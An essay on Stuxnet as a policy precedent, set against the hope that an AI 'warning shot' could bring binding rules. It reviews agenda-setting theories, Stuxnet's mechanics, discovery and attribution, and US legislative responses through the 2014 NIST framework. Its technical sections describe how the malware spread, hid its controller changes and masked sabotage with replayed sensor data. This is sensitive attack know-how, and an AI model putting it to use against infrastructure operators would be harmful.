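# Stuxnet as a precedent: whether cyberattacks lead to lasting security rules, and whether AI incidents could do the same

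## How an incident can lead to stricter rules

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was the first known malicious program built to damage industrial equipment. Officials and security specialists often cite it as the event that made governments and industry take the security of such equipment seriously. Some people now expect artificial intelligence to follow the same course. They hope binding safety rules would follow a bad enough "warning shot," which in AI policy debates means an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. Whether Stuxnet supports that hope depends on what it changed and on how incidents change policy in general.

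### The equipment

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, software and controllers that run a physical process such as power generation, water treatment or manufacturing. Small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. A PLC reads sensors for values such as temperature, pressure and valve position, runs its stored program, and adjusts the motors and valves accordingly, usually many times a second. Engineers load the program from an ordinary computer, and operators follow the process on screens that display the values the controllers send. An intruder who rewrites the program can therefore change what the machinery does, and can keep the operators from noticing by also falsifying the values on their screens.

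Operational technology (OT) is the broader term for all computing that acts on physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles business data. Businesses such as bakeries and car washes use OT too, but the policy argument is mostly about critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as electricity, water, fuel and telecommunications.

IT departments install security fixes ("patches") every few weeks and replace laptops every few years, but OT owners usually can't update or replace equipment that often. A controller may stay in service for 20 years or more, and patching it can mean stopping the process it runs, which a refinery or power station may do only during planned maintenance, a year or several years apart. The manufacturer has to test the patch first, because a faulty update to a controller can shut down a plant or hurt someone.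 Older machines may have no patch at all, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product or gone out of business. Some of the worst weaknesses are part of the design. For example, Modbus, a language for sending commands to controllers, dates from 1979 and is still common, but its basic form has no way to check who sent a command. The owner of such equipment can replace it or isolate it from other networks, and both cost money. These limits affect any rule for control systems, so even operators who act promptly to comply may need years to change their equipment.

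### Kinds of rule

"New rules" can mean anything from a web page of advice to an act of Congress. The table lists the main kinds used in the United States, where most of the well-documented cases come from.

| Kind | Who issues it | Must operators obey? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An agency, with little formal procedure | No | The agency rewrites or withdraws it |
| Voluntary standard or framework | A standards body, an industry group or an agency | No, unless a law or contract requires it | The publisher replaces it, or firms stop using it |
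| Emergency order | An agency or the president, under powers that a statute already grants | Usually yes | It often expires on a set date unless the issuer renews it |
| Regulation | An agency, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments | Yes | The agency repeals it by a similar procedure, or a court strikes it down |
| Statute | Congress | Yes, where it sets a duty directly | Congress repeals it, or it reaches an expiry date written into it |

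A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty. One of the lighter examples is an incident reporting duty, which requires an organisation to tell an authority about a security or safety incident within a set time. Statutes are often the strongest kind of binding rule, but many only instruct an agency to write a regulation, and operators may have no new duty until the agency finishes. Regulators sometimes make compliance with a voluntary industry standard compulsory. Emergency orders arrive fastest after an attack, but they are also among the easiest rules to let lapse.

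### Kingdon: a solution has to be waiting

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon describes policymaking as three streams that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, and in the politics stream, elections, public mood and the balance of interests shift. Sometimes a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a new policy can pass. This period is called a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting chance to join the streams.

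Advocates may have to produce a remedy before anyone in power is looking for one, because attention moves on too fast to develop it after an attack (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Kingdon's successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in *Tips for policy success*, on the Australian policy blog Power to Persuade). They still often fail. Many policy windows, or opportunities to change policy, open, but most close before anyone has the chance to use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis. A window can close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves, the problem merely appears fixed, or no single proposal stands out, according to the summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*.

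Kingdon's account predicts that an attack will lead to a new rule only if someone had drafted a workable one before the attack and political conditions happen to favor it. If specialists were still arguing about what to require, the likely result is hearings and perhaps some guidance.

### Birkland: some events are better at this than others

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked which events get this kind of attention. *The politicisation of internet privacy regulation* (Antoine, 2023) quotes in full his 1997 definition of a focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively uncommon. People can reasonably call it harmful or see in it the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers learn of the event at the same time as the public.

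Antoine then describes two mechanisms. News coverage makes an obscure issue visible, so more groups feel it concerns them. The event also exposes a failure of existing policy, which gives critics of that policy an opening to promote alternatives. Both mechanisms intensify the debate and bring more people into it. Whether new policy follows depends on further conditions, which Antoine explicitly leaves aside.

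Some cyberattacks fit the definition better than others. An attack that cuts off a region's electricity meets every part of it. Covert sabotage may not, because intruders may be inside a network for months, the victim and its government may know about the attack long before the public does, and analysts may need months more to work out what the malicious code was for. An attack that did little damage can still meet the clause about future harm if it showed what the next one could do. Birkland's account predicts that attention will rise most sharply after attacks whose effects people can see the same day, and more slowly and weakly after attacks that only experts can interpret.

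### Downs: attention fades when the bill arrives

Anthony Downs, an economist, described the "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. In Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972) a problem passes through five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem is already bad (often at its worst), and only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with great confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
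3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that some of the arrangements behind the problem benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The problem settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems follow this pattern. They tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and offer nothing exciting to show on television after the initial drama. Control-system security seems to have all three traits. Few people have ever lost water or power because of a hacker, old equipment with convenient remote access saves owners and customers money, and there is little to film in a well-configured network. Because replacing working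 machinery is expensive, the third stage should come quickly too.

Downs's account predicts a burst of promises after an attack, followed by a partial retreat. Agencies and programmes that governments create at the peak of public attention "almost always persist", Downs wrote, and the problem keeps getting more attention than it did before the public noticed it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after people realise the cost of solving the problem. The order matters because a law passed early creates a programme with staff, a budget and clients, which will not dissolve by itself when enthusiasm fades. If people realise the cost before a law passes, government may never create the programme.

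Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, has not held up well. The agency was set up for the War on Poverty and still existed when he wrote, but a successor replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981. Peters and Hogwood call it "maintenance" when an organisation continues with the same task, "succession" when a new one with a similar task replaces it, and "termination" when it disappears without a replacement. They counted 2,071 such changes, including new foundings, in the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs on attention, but it is weaker evidence about rules because, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledge, a government can reorganise an agency without changing what anyone outside it has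 to do.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long stillness, then a lurch

Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium is meant to explain why policy barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal at once. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) opens with a reversal in American opinion about nuclear power. In 1955 Americans believed nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter, and 20 years later they were just as sure it was dangerous.

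A legislature can't debate thousands of issues at once, so specialists handle most of them out of public view. When one interest dominates a group of these specialists, *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) calls the result a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on a policy image, which is a simple and widely accepted idea of what the policy is for, and on a venue, which is the institution with the authority to decide. While both stay in place, pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other, as with a thermostat. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones) calls this negative feedback. Insiders can also dismiss anyone who wants radical change as uninformed or irresponsible.

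A policy monopoly breaks when people come to see the issue differently. New participants decide that it concerns them, and it moves up to Congress and the president, who deal with only a few issues at a time. Positive feedback follows, as political discussion raises public concern and public concern prompts more political discussion. A single large shock can start this process, but so can an accumulation of small events. The new participants then secure their gains by creating institutions, which often last after public attention fades.

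On this account, most attacks change little because the engineers, manufacturers and officials who already handle the subject respond with small adjustments. Occasionally an attack leads to rewritten rules, but the size of an attack is a poor guide to whether it will. A change in who decides is a better sign, for instance when control-system security moves from industry committees, which treat it as a matter of engineering reliability, to the president's staff, who treat it as a matter of national security.

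These theories overlap (Baumgartner and Jones built partly on Downs) but differ in emphasis. For Kingdon the state of the draft matters most, while Birkland looks at the event itself. Downs, like Baumgartner and Jones, expects what governments build at the peak of attention to survive, so a string of rules withdrawn within a few years would count against both theories, at least if the agencies that wrote the rules disappeared too. There is also a danger of fitting a theory to any outcome after the fact. If no rule passed, for example, one can always say that Kingdon's window was not really open. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's scheme superficially, and that the flexibility which makes it popular is also its weakness.

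### Five questions for every case

One guard against this is to put the same questions to every incident, in an order that separates noise from results.

1. Did attention rise? News coverage, legislative hearings and opinion polls are the usual measures.
2. Did officials act? This takes in guidance, new offices, budgets and emergency orders.
3. Did a binding rule follow, with a penalty for ignoring it?
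4. Did practice change? Operators may comply on paper, and they may also improve their security with no rule at all, because a customer or an insurer insists.
5. Did the rule last? A lasting rule is a binding rule still in force and enforced at least five years after the incident. For newer rules, the test is whether it has survived a change of government.

An incident can do well on the first two and fail the rest, and anyone who looks only at the year after an attack will tend to overestimate its effect.

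Answering each question also requires estimating what would have happened without the incident. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to find out what was already under way. Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule in March, hackers disrupt a waterworks in June, and the rule takes effect in December. An account that starts in June would credit the hackers with the whole rule, even though the draft might have passed without them, perhaps later or in a weaker form. Antoine makes a similar point about public controversy, which may already be growing when an event occurs, so that campaigners use the event to promote a cause they already had.

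The check applies to every item on the list. Press coverage may have been rising for years before the attack. Officials may already have had the money for a new office. Operators may have been replacing old controllers on a normal schedule. A rule may have lasted because a second incident renewed the pressure.

Kingdon's argument makes it harder to test whether an incident led to a rule. If rules pass only when a draft is ready, then nearly every successful rule will have a history from before the incident, and finding that history does not show that the incident was irrelevant. The test should be whether the draft was already progressing toward adoption. A bill that passed six weeks after an attack, having failed in three successive sessions, is decent evidence that the attack helped, while a regulation that came out on the date its agency had announced two years earlier is not. It also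 helps to look at countries or industries that the incident did not affect, since similar rules there at the same time suggest a common cause. This test can also miss an incident's effect, since an attack may stop a government from repealing a rule and so produce no visible change.

Even good data may not show what caused a policy change. When Baumgartner and colleagues studied the US crime law of 1968, they had decades of figures on press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings. All three rose together just before Congress acted, and federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They concluded that they could not say which of the three was the primary cause.

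## What Stuxnet did and how it was found

### The plant at Natanz

Stuxnet targeted an underground plant near Natanz, in central Iran, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that most reactors and bombs need. To raise that share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in a centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder that rotates very fast. The heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, so pipes can draw off the gas richer in uranium-235 separately. A single centrifuge separates very little, so Natanz ran them in cascades of 164, which passed the gas through 15 stages. The plant worried other governments because the same machines that enrich uranium to a few percent for power stations can go on to make material for a weapon.

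In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-system consultant Ralph Langner (2013) traces the centrifuge, called the IR-1, to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably and settled for building new ones faster than the old ones broke. The plant also had a protection system to keep a cascade running when centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate dangerously, three valves cut it off from the pipes, and technicians could replace it while the others kept spinning. Because broken centrifuges were normal at Natanz, a saboteur could break a few more without it looking like an attack.

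### Getting in

Siemens PLCs ran both the valves and the motors. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in. The weak point was the engineers' Windows computers, which ran Step 7, the Siemens software for programming PLCs.

Stuxnet came in two main versions. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that work on the older one had begun by November 2005 and that it was circulating by November 2007. It could spread only inside Step 7 project files, so someone had to open an infected file on the right kind of computer. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, told Congress in July 2025 that the attackers had needed an insider to deliver the code (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026).

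The newer version, from 2009, could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched, and two stolen digital certificates made parts of it look like legitimate drivers. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant and had to rely on chance. They still chose their starting points carefully. Each copy kept a list of the computers it had passed through, which let the security company Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the attackers infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, some more than once. Langner thinks they were contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but could bring their own laptops inside.

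Stuxnet's creators probably could not control it once it was inside, so they had built in everything it needed, including a way to recognise the target. The newer version looked for one model of Siemens PLC with a particular communications card. It then counted the attached frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. The attack required at least 33, made by either Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland. Symantec found that the program then monitored the motors for about 13 days to check that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). A cement works with Siemens controllers could therefore be infected without damage to its machinery.

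### The valves

The older version attacked the protection system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reconstructs what probably happened in a cascade. Stuxnet shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges while gas kept flowing into the other 54. The attack stopped after a fixed time, which Zetter gives as two hours, or when the pressure reached five times its normal value.

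A fivefold rise in pressure was about enough to turn the uranium hexafluoride gas solid. The gas normally presses on the centrifuge wall at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760), so the rise would bring it to between 100 and 150, and it solidifies at around 130. If the solid builds up unevenly on a spinning rotor, the rotor wobbles and can strike its casing. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade if those in the stage where gas enters survived.

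Stuxnet recorded the sensor readings before closing the valves and played them back during the attack, so the plant looked normal to its operators. Langner, who studied the code, found a 21-second recording running in a loop, whereas Zetter described 30 days of recording. Either way, the playback worked because the alarm software relied on the same values from the PLC as the operators' screens did. The PLC's legitimate program also received the false readings, which showed nothing to correct. An engineer who later looked up the pressure at the time of the trouble would have found it normal, and would probably have blamed a bad part or careless assembly.

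Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controller's program. Step 7 communicates with a PLC through a single library file, which Stuxnet replaced with its own. Symantec found that the replacement passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions straight through and intercepted the other 16, including those for reading and writing blocks of code. Engineers who inspected the PLC therefore saw a clean program. Zetter testified that if they wiped it and loaded a fresh copy, Stuxnet infected that too.

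### The rotors

The newer version attacked the motors. In Zetter's account it raised the frequency from 1,064 Hz to 1,400 Hz for 15 minutes and then restored it. Thirteen days later it cut the frequency to 2 Hz for 50 minutes and restored it again. (Symantec's figures differ slightly, with a peak of 1,410 Hz and a wait of about 27 days after the first attack.)

The stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so going from 1,064 to 1,400 Hz increases it by about 73 percent. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that at 1,410 Hz the wall of an IR-1 moves at 443 metres per second, which is within the range of about 440 to 450 at which the aluminium tube fails. They doubted that the rotors always reached that speed, because the attack was short and a motor takes minutes to speed up. The 50-minute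 slowdown may also have reduced their speed by less than 200 Hz. But a rotor can break without reaching either extreme, because it vibrates violently at certain speeds in between. Slowing down also lets the separated isotopes mix again, which wastes earlier enrichment.

Sources disagree on how this version stayed hidden. Zetter testified that it replayed recorded data, as the valve version did. Langner calls that claim the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet. In his reading, the attack code suspended the controller's normal program, so any screen kept showing the last speed. Since a centrifuge is supposed to run at constant speed, the unchanged reading looked normal. Symantec found that the original code stopped during an attack, which favours Langner's account. Langner adds that anyone in the hall without ear protection should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow down.

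Neither version tried to wreck the whole plant at once. According to Langner, Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges operating and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010, so destroying many at once would have revealed the attack without gaining much more time. According to Zetter, the aim was to slow enrichment until diplomacy could bring Iran to negotiate.

### How much damage it did

The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who inferred it from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. They had no account from inside the plant. In November 2009 inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges, the highest count up to then. The February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The researchers concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000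 machines that winter, presumably because they had broken. Zetter (2011) describes technicians hauling them out one by one.

Later accounts often leave out the doubts about whether Stuxnet caused the losses. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used frequency converters from the two manufacturers. A badly made batch of centrifuges might also explain the losses, although it would not explain why the machines had lasted so long. Output of enriched uranium rose that winter. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", which supports the idea of an attack, but he did not say how many.

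Even less is certain about the valve version. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's early period, and that output per machine fell sharply in late 2008. Either Stuxnet or incompetence could have caused both problems.

Analysts also disagree about how long all this delayed Iran. Langner estimated two years. Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, saw at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* supports Lindsay's view with figures showing that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial, judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thought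 the attack might even have been a net benefit to Tehran. She reasoned, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise never have noticed.

Iran's stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not prove that the attack failed. But the measurable loss is small. PBS (2011) reported from the IAEA's figures that Iran had 5,184 centrifuges enriching in February 2011, having recovered from a drop of about 1,000 roughly 18 months earlier. If a fifth of the plant's capacity was missing for that whole period, Iran lost between three and four months of full output. This rough estimate leaves out any harm to the machines that kept running. Still, most of a two-year delay would have to come from effects that nobody outside Iran can measure, such as the time engineers spent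 looking for faults in the wrong place.

### Discovery

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported a program that spread through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. By then the newer version had spread far beyond Natanz. Langner thinks contractors took infected laptops to their other clients, whose networks connected to still others. He rejects a popular explanation, that a programming error let it spread from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code for spreading. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Zetter put the eventual total in the millions.

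Analysts first thought Stuxnet was espionage. Zetter told Congress that all the attacks security researchers had found in circulation until then were either crime or spying. Stuxnet searched every new computer for Siemens software, so it looked like an attempt, probably Chinese, to steal factory designs.

That reading became hard to sustain on 6 August, when Symantec reported that Stuxnet could insert code into a PLC and hide it there. A spy would want to copy the controller's program but would have little reason to rewrite it. Yet seven weeks later an Iranian official was still describing Stuxnet as a program meant to send production data abroad, according to *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a report for the US Congress. Early press reports focused on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr.

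What identified the target was a pair of numbers for which the code searched. They turned out to be identification numbers that an industry body assigns to equipment makers, and they belonged to the converters from Fararo Paya and Vacon. Symantec published this on 12 November. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, warned that such converters have many uses besides centrifuges. Three days after Symantec's announcement, Langner published the replay trick, which he had found in a part of the code written for a larger controller. (Symantec confirmed it in February 2011 without giving him credit, as The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) complained.)

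A frequency in Stuxnet's code was matched to Natanz in December. An official from a government that followed Iran's programme had told Albright's institute in 2008 that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 Hz, and the code restored the motors to exactly that value. The valve attack took longer to understand. Someone had uploaded a sample of the older version to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company had recognised it. Symantec published its analysis of that version in February 2013.

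### Attribution

In December 2010 Kerr and colleagues could only list the countries that observers thought had the skill and motive to build Stuxnet: the United States, Israel, Britain, Russia, China and France. The following month, the New York Times reported that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli project, and that Israel had tested it on centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* drew attention to the report at the time. In June 2012 Times reporter David Sanger gave a fuller account, citing officials who described a secret campaign called Olympic Games.

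Technical evidence had already pointed to a state. Stuxnet's developers apparently knew which frequency converters Natanz used, which even the IAEA's inspectors did not know. Langner argues that they also needed a working test cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have responded differently. This evidence rules out criminals and most governments, but it doesn't establish which state was responsible. The case against the United States and Israel rests on what officials told reporters. It is widely accepted, although neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

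### Why it was an awkward case for policymakers

Outsiders could work out how Stuxnet functioned because it had left copies of itself in more than 155 countries. Analysts at private companies took it apart without help from Iran or the attackers and published what they found. The code showed in detail what the attack was designed to do, but the public learned much less about the damage it did. As Langner points out, no outsider knows how many controllers at Natanz it infected.

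The damage was also remote for Americans. It happened underground in a hostile country over many months, and nobody lost power or water. Stuxnet fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event mainly because greater harm could follow. That risk was easy to explain because American plants use the same kinds of controller. A Senate committee took it up in November 2010, while analysts were still identifying the target.

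How much future harm to expect depended on who could repeat the attack. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet's complexity that such operations are harder than people assume and mostly help states that are already strong. Langner's analysis implied that much of the complexity was optional. He estimated, in a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. A saboteur who doesn't mind being noticed can skip that, and can choose a power station or chemical plant with standard equipment. Langner's argument is more convincing for crude attacks, though Lindsay's holds for anything as precise as the attack on Natanz. Patching could fix the Windows flaws Stuxnet needed to spread, but it offered limited protection because the attack used only legitimate product features on the controllers.

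If the reporting on Stuxnet's authorship is right, some officials in Washington knew years before the public did that software could wreck machinery through these controllers. They had a reason not to warn American operators, because the warning would have reached Iranian ones as well. Meanwhile, the US government was spending heavily on its own cyberattack capabilities and setting up a military Cyber Command. Langner thought Stuxnet had its largest effects on American military strategy rather than at Natanz.

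## What governments did after Stuxnet

### What already existed

The United States regulated some control systems before Stuxnet became public. In March 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a cybersecurity rule for the nuclear power stations it licenses. Operators had to give "high assurance" that an attacker could not subvert the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response. They had to submit their plans by November 2009, and most took until about 2017 to carry them out fully. The rule built on orders the commission issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Regulators had also approved mandatory security standards for the power grid in 2008, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had regulated high-risk chemical plants since 2007.

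In most other industries DHS could only offer help. Its control-systems programme began in 2004 and by late 2010 had trained over 16,000 people and assessed more than 50 sites, according to testimony in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cyber Security--2010* (2011). Officials also knew that software could break machinery. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, DHS destroyed a generator by sending it remote commands. The control-system engineer Joseph Weiss had briefed another Senate committee on the general problem in *Control Systems Cyber Security* (2009).

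Congress also had a draft law. Joe Lieberman, the independent who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Susan Collins, its senior Republican, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act (S. 3480) a week before VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet. They had spent more than a year drafting it with the Democrat Tom Carper, according to the committee's *Senators Lieberman, Collins, Carper Highlight Privacy, Civil Liberties Protections in Cybersecurity Legislation* (2010). The committee approved it on 24 June by unanimous voice vote. Stuxnet got its first publicity in July, according to *Stuxnet Requires Better Critical Infrastructure Security Approach* (Prince, 2010). Until then, the bill's supporters had used disasters then in the news to argue for it. On 16 June, Representative Jane Harman compared a major cyberattack to the oil pouring into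 the Gulf of Mexico, in *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (Harman, 2010).

S. 3480 would have let DHS set security requirements for the most important privately owned systems. Owners could have chosen how to meet them, but would have needed DHS to approve their plans and would have had to report significant breaches. The bill covered only systems whose disruption could cause a national or regional catastrophe, a threshold that an ordinary town waterworks would have fallen far below. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), DHS judged whether a disruption would be catastrophic by some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in first-year losses, mass evacuations lasting over a month and severe harm to national security.

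### The hearing of 17 November 2010

The committee held its hearing on Stuxnet two weeks after the midterm elections, when Lieberman already expected Congress to run out of time to pass the bill. Three senators attended, and floor votes limited the hearing to 75 minutes.

Sean McGurk, who ran DHS's cybersecurity operations centre, called Stuxnet a "game changer". His staff had run it on real Siemens equipment in an Idaho laboratory to see what it would do. He was most worried that others would reuse it, because it was modular and someone could replace the part that attacked the Siemens controllers. He would not discuss who had built it or why, and said that the code did not identify a particular facility.

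Michael Assante, a former security chief at the body that writes the power grid's standards, asked for the most. He wanted the government to require both infrastructure owners and equipment makers to report attacks on control systems. He also wanted new performance-based regulation, a multi-year research programme and realistic training for operators. But he was scathing about the existing rules. He said utilities treated the grid's 43 security requirements as a checklist, and the standards had become a "glass ceiling" for many security programmes. He also warned that manufacturers were putting control systems on the same networks as the safety systems meant to catch their failures.

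Dean Turner of Symantec had counted about 44,000 infections worldwide, including some 1,600 in the United States. About 50 of the American computers had the Siemens software that Stuxnet looked for. Turner doubted that many similar attacks would follow soon, since few groups had the resources for them. He advised running current antivirus software, installing patches quickly and knowing what equipment one owns. Assante had already argued that Stuxnet's creators would have found a way around such defences.

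Lieberman then asked whether voluntary measures could be enough. McGurk acknowledged that DHS could help a company only when the company asked, and that the results could have been better, but he did not request more power. Turner had endorsed S. 3480 in his opening statement, yet he answered that the main need was better communication. Mark Gandy, speaking for the chemical industry, said voluntary work was going well. Only Assante said clearly that the government needed new authority.

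In *Impressions from the US Senate's hearing on Stuxnet* (2010), Langner was pleased that the senators understood the size of the problem but annoyed that they let McGurk "get away with saying nothing". In *Senators mull bill to require private sector reporting of cyberattacks* (2010), Nextgov reported that senators were considering requiring companies to report cyberattacks "in the wake of Stuxnet", although the bill they had approved in June already included such a requirement.

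### How the mandatory bill became voluntary

The committee's December 2010 report in support of the bill cites Stuxnet twice, once in a list of recent security breaches and once as proof that attacks on control systems were no longer theoretical. The bill expired when that Congress ended. Lieberman blamed the White House for engaging too late, and other committees also claimed a say in the bill.

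Its successor, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, combined the work of several committees and reached the Senate on 14 February 2012. DHS would have assessed which industries faced the greatest risk and then set performance requirements for their most critical systems, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2012). Systems that were already secure enough would have been exempt, and owners could have challenged a listing in federal court in Washington (legal summary in Mondaq, 2012). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) expected the grid's existing standards to stay unchanged.

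The bill also barred the government from regulating how companies design information technology products. Read broadly, this would have protected controller makers, even though Stuxnet had worked by misusing features designed into their controllers. Assante had told the committee that security would stay reactive unless technology providers also took responsibility.

Business groups objected to the requirements, and by summer the sponsors did not have the votes. Their revision of 19 July, S. 3414, made the security practices voluntary. Under *The Revised Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), industry groups would propose practices and a council of federal agencies would approve or amend them. A company that joined could certify its own compliance or hire an outside assessor. In return, it would get protection from punitive damages after an attack, faster security clearances, and priority for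 technical help. The bill kept one requirement, that owners of the most critical systems report significant incidents.

That concession gained the sponsors little. The Senate's majority leader, Harry Reid, complained in the Congressional Record (2012) that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had opposed the bill because it was mandatory and kept opposing it after it became voluntary. In a letter to senators, printed in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), the Chamber said it expected the new council to gain overwhelming authority over businesses, and companies to spend money on compliance instead of defence. It thought the protection from lawsuits was too weak, and it objected to a clause that might force companies to disclose attacks publicly. It also warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard of senators.

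Some senators distrusted DHS in particular. Charles Grassley pointed to its chemical-plant programme, which covered more than 4,000 sites, had cost nearly $500 million and had only just begun approving security plans after five years. The comparison was fair because the programme was the closest existing model for what the bill had first proposed. (Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in 2023.) Kay Bailey Hutchison and other Republicans preferred a rival bill that dealt mainly with sharing information about threats and let companies send it straight to defence agencies.

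On 2 August 2012 the Cybersecurity Act got 52 votes in the Senate, with 46 against, short of the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012). Reid voted against it only because Senate rules let someone on the winning side call for another vote. He did so on 14 November, and the bill lost again, 51 to 47. Both times, five Democrats opposed it and four Republicans supported it, so the Senate did not split purely along party lines.

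Opponents also complained that they could not offer amendments. Just before the November vote, John McCain asked to offer about five, and Lieberman said he was sure Reid would agree. The bill still fell nine votes short, which suggests that procedure was not the main obstacle. That month, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Laws Relating to Cybersecurity* (2012) noted that several cybersecurity bills had advanced in Congress but none had become law.

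In the November debate, senators mentioned a virus at a Saudi oil company, attacks on American banks' websites, the 2007 attacks on Estonia, Hurricane Sandy and 11 September, but not Stuxnet. Two years had passed since its discovery, and press reports that June had attributed it to the United States, which made it an awkward example for a senator asking for protection against foreign attackers.

### Executive Order 13636 and the NIST framework

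President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. A law firm's commentary in Mondaq (2013) called it the White House's response to the failed bill. An executive order cannot create new legal duties for private companies or shield them from lawsuits, so Obama could use only powers that agencies already held. The order directed agencies to share more threat information with companies and to list the infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic. According to the White House's summary, it also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops technical standards, to build a framework from existing voluntary standards and industry practice.

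The order did leave one route to binding rules. Agencies that already regulated an industry's security had to report whether their requirements were adequate. In May 2014 the White House announced that existing rules plus voluntary partnerships were enough for the agencies it had reviewed, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water.

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, after a year of public workshops. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divides these into 98 outcomes. Each outcome refers to longer standards that explain how to achieve it, including the main international series for control systems.

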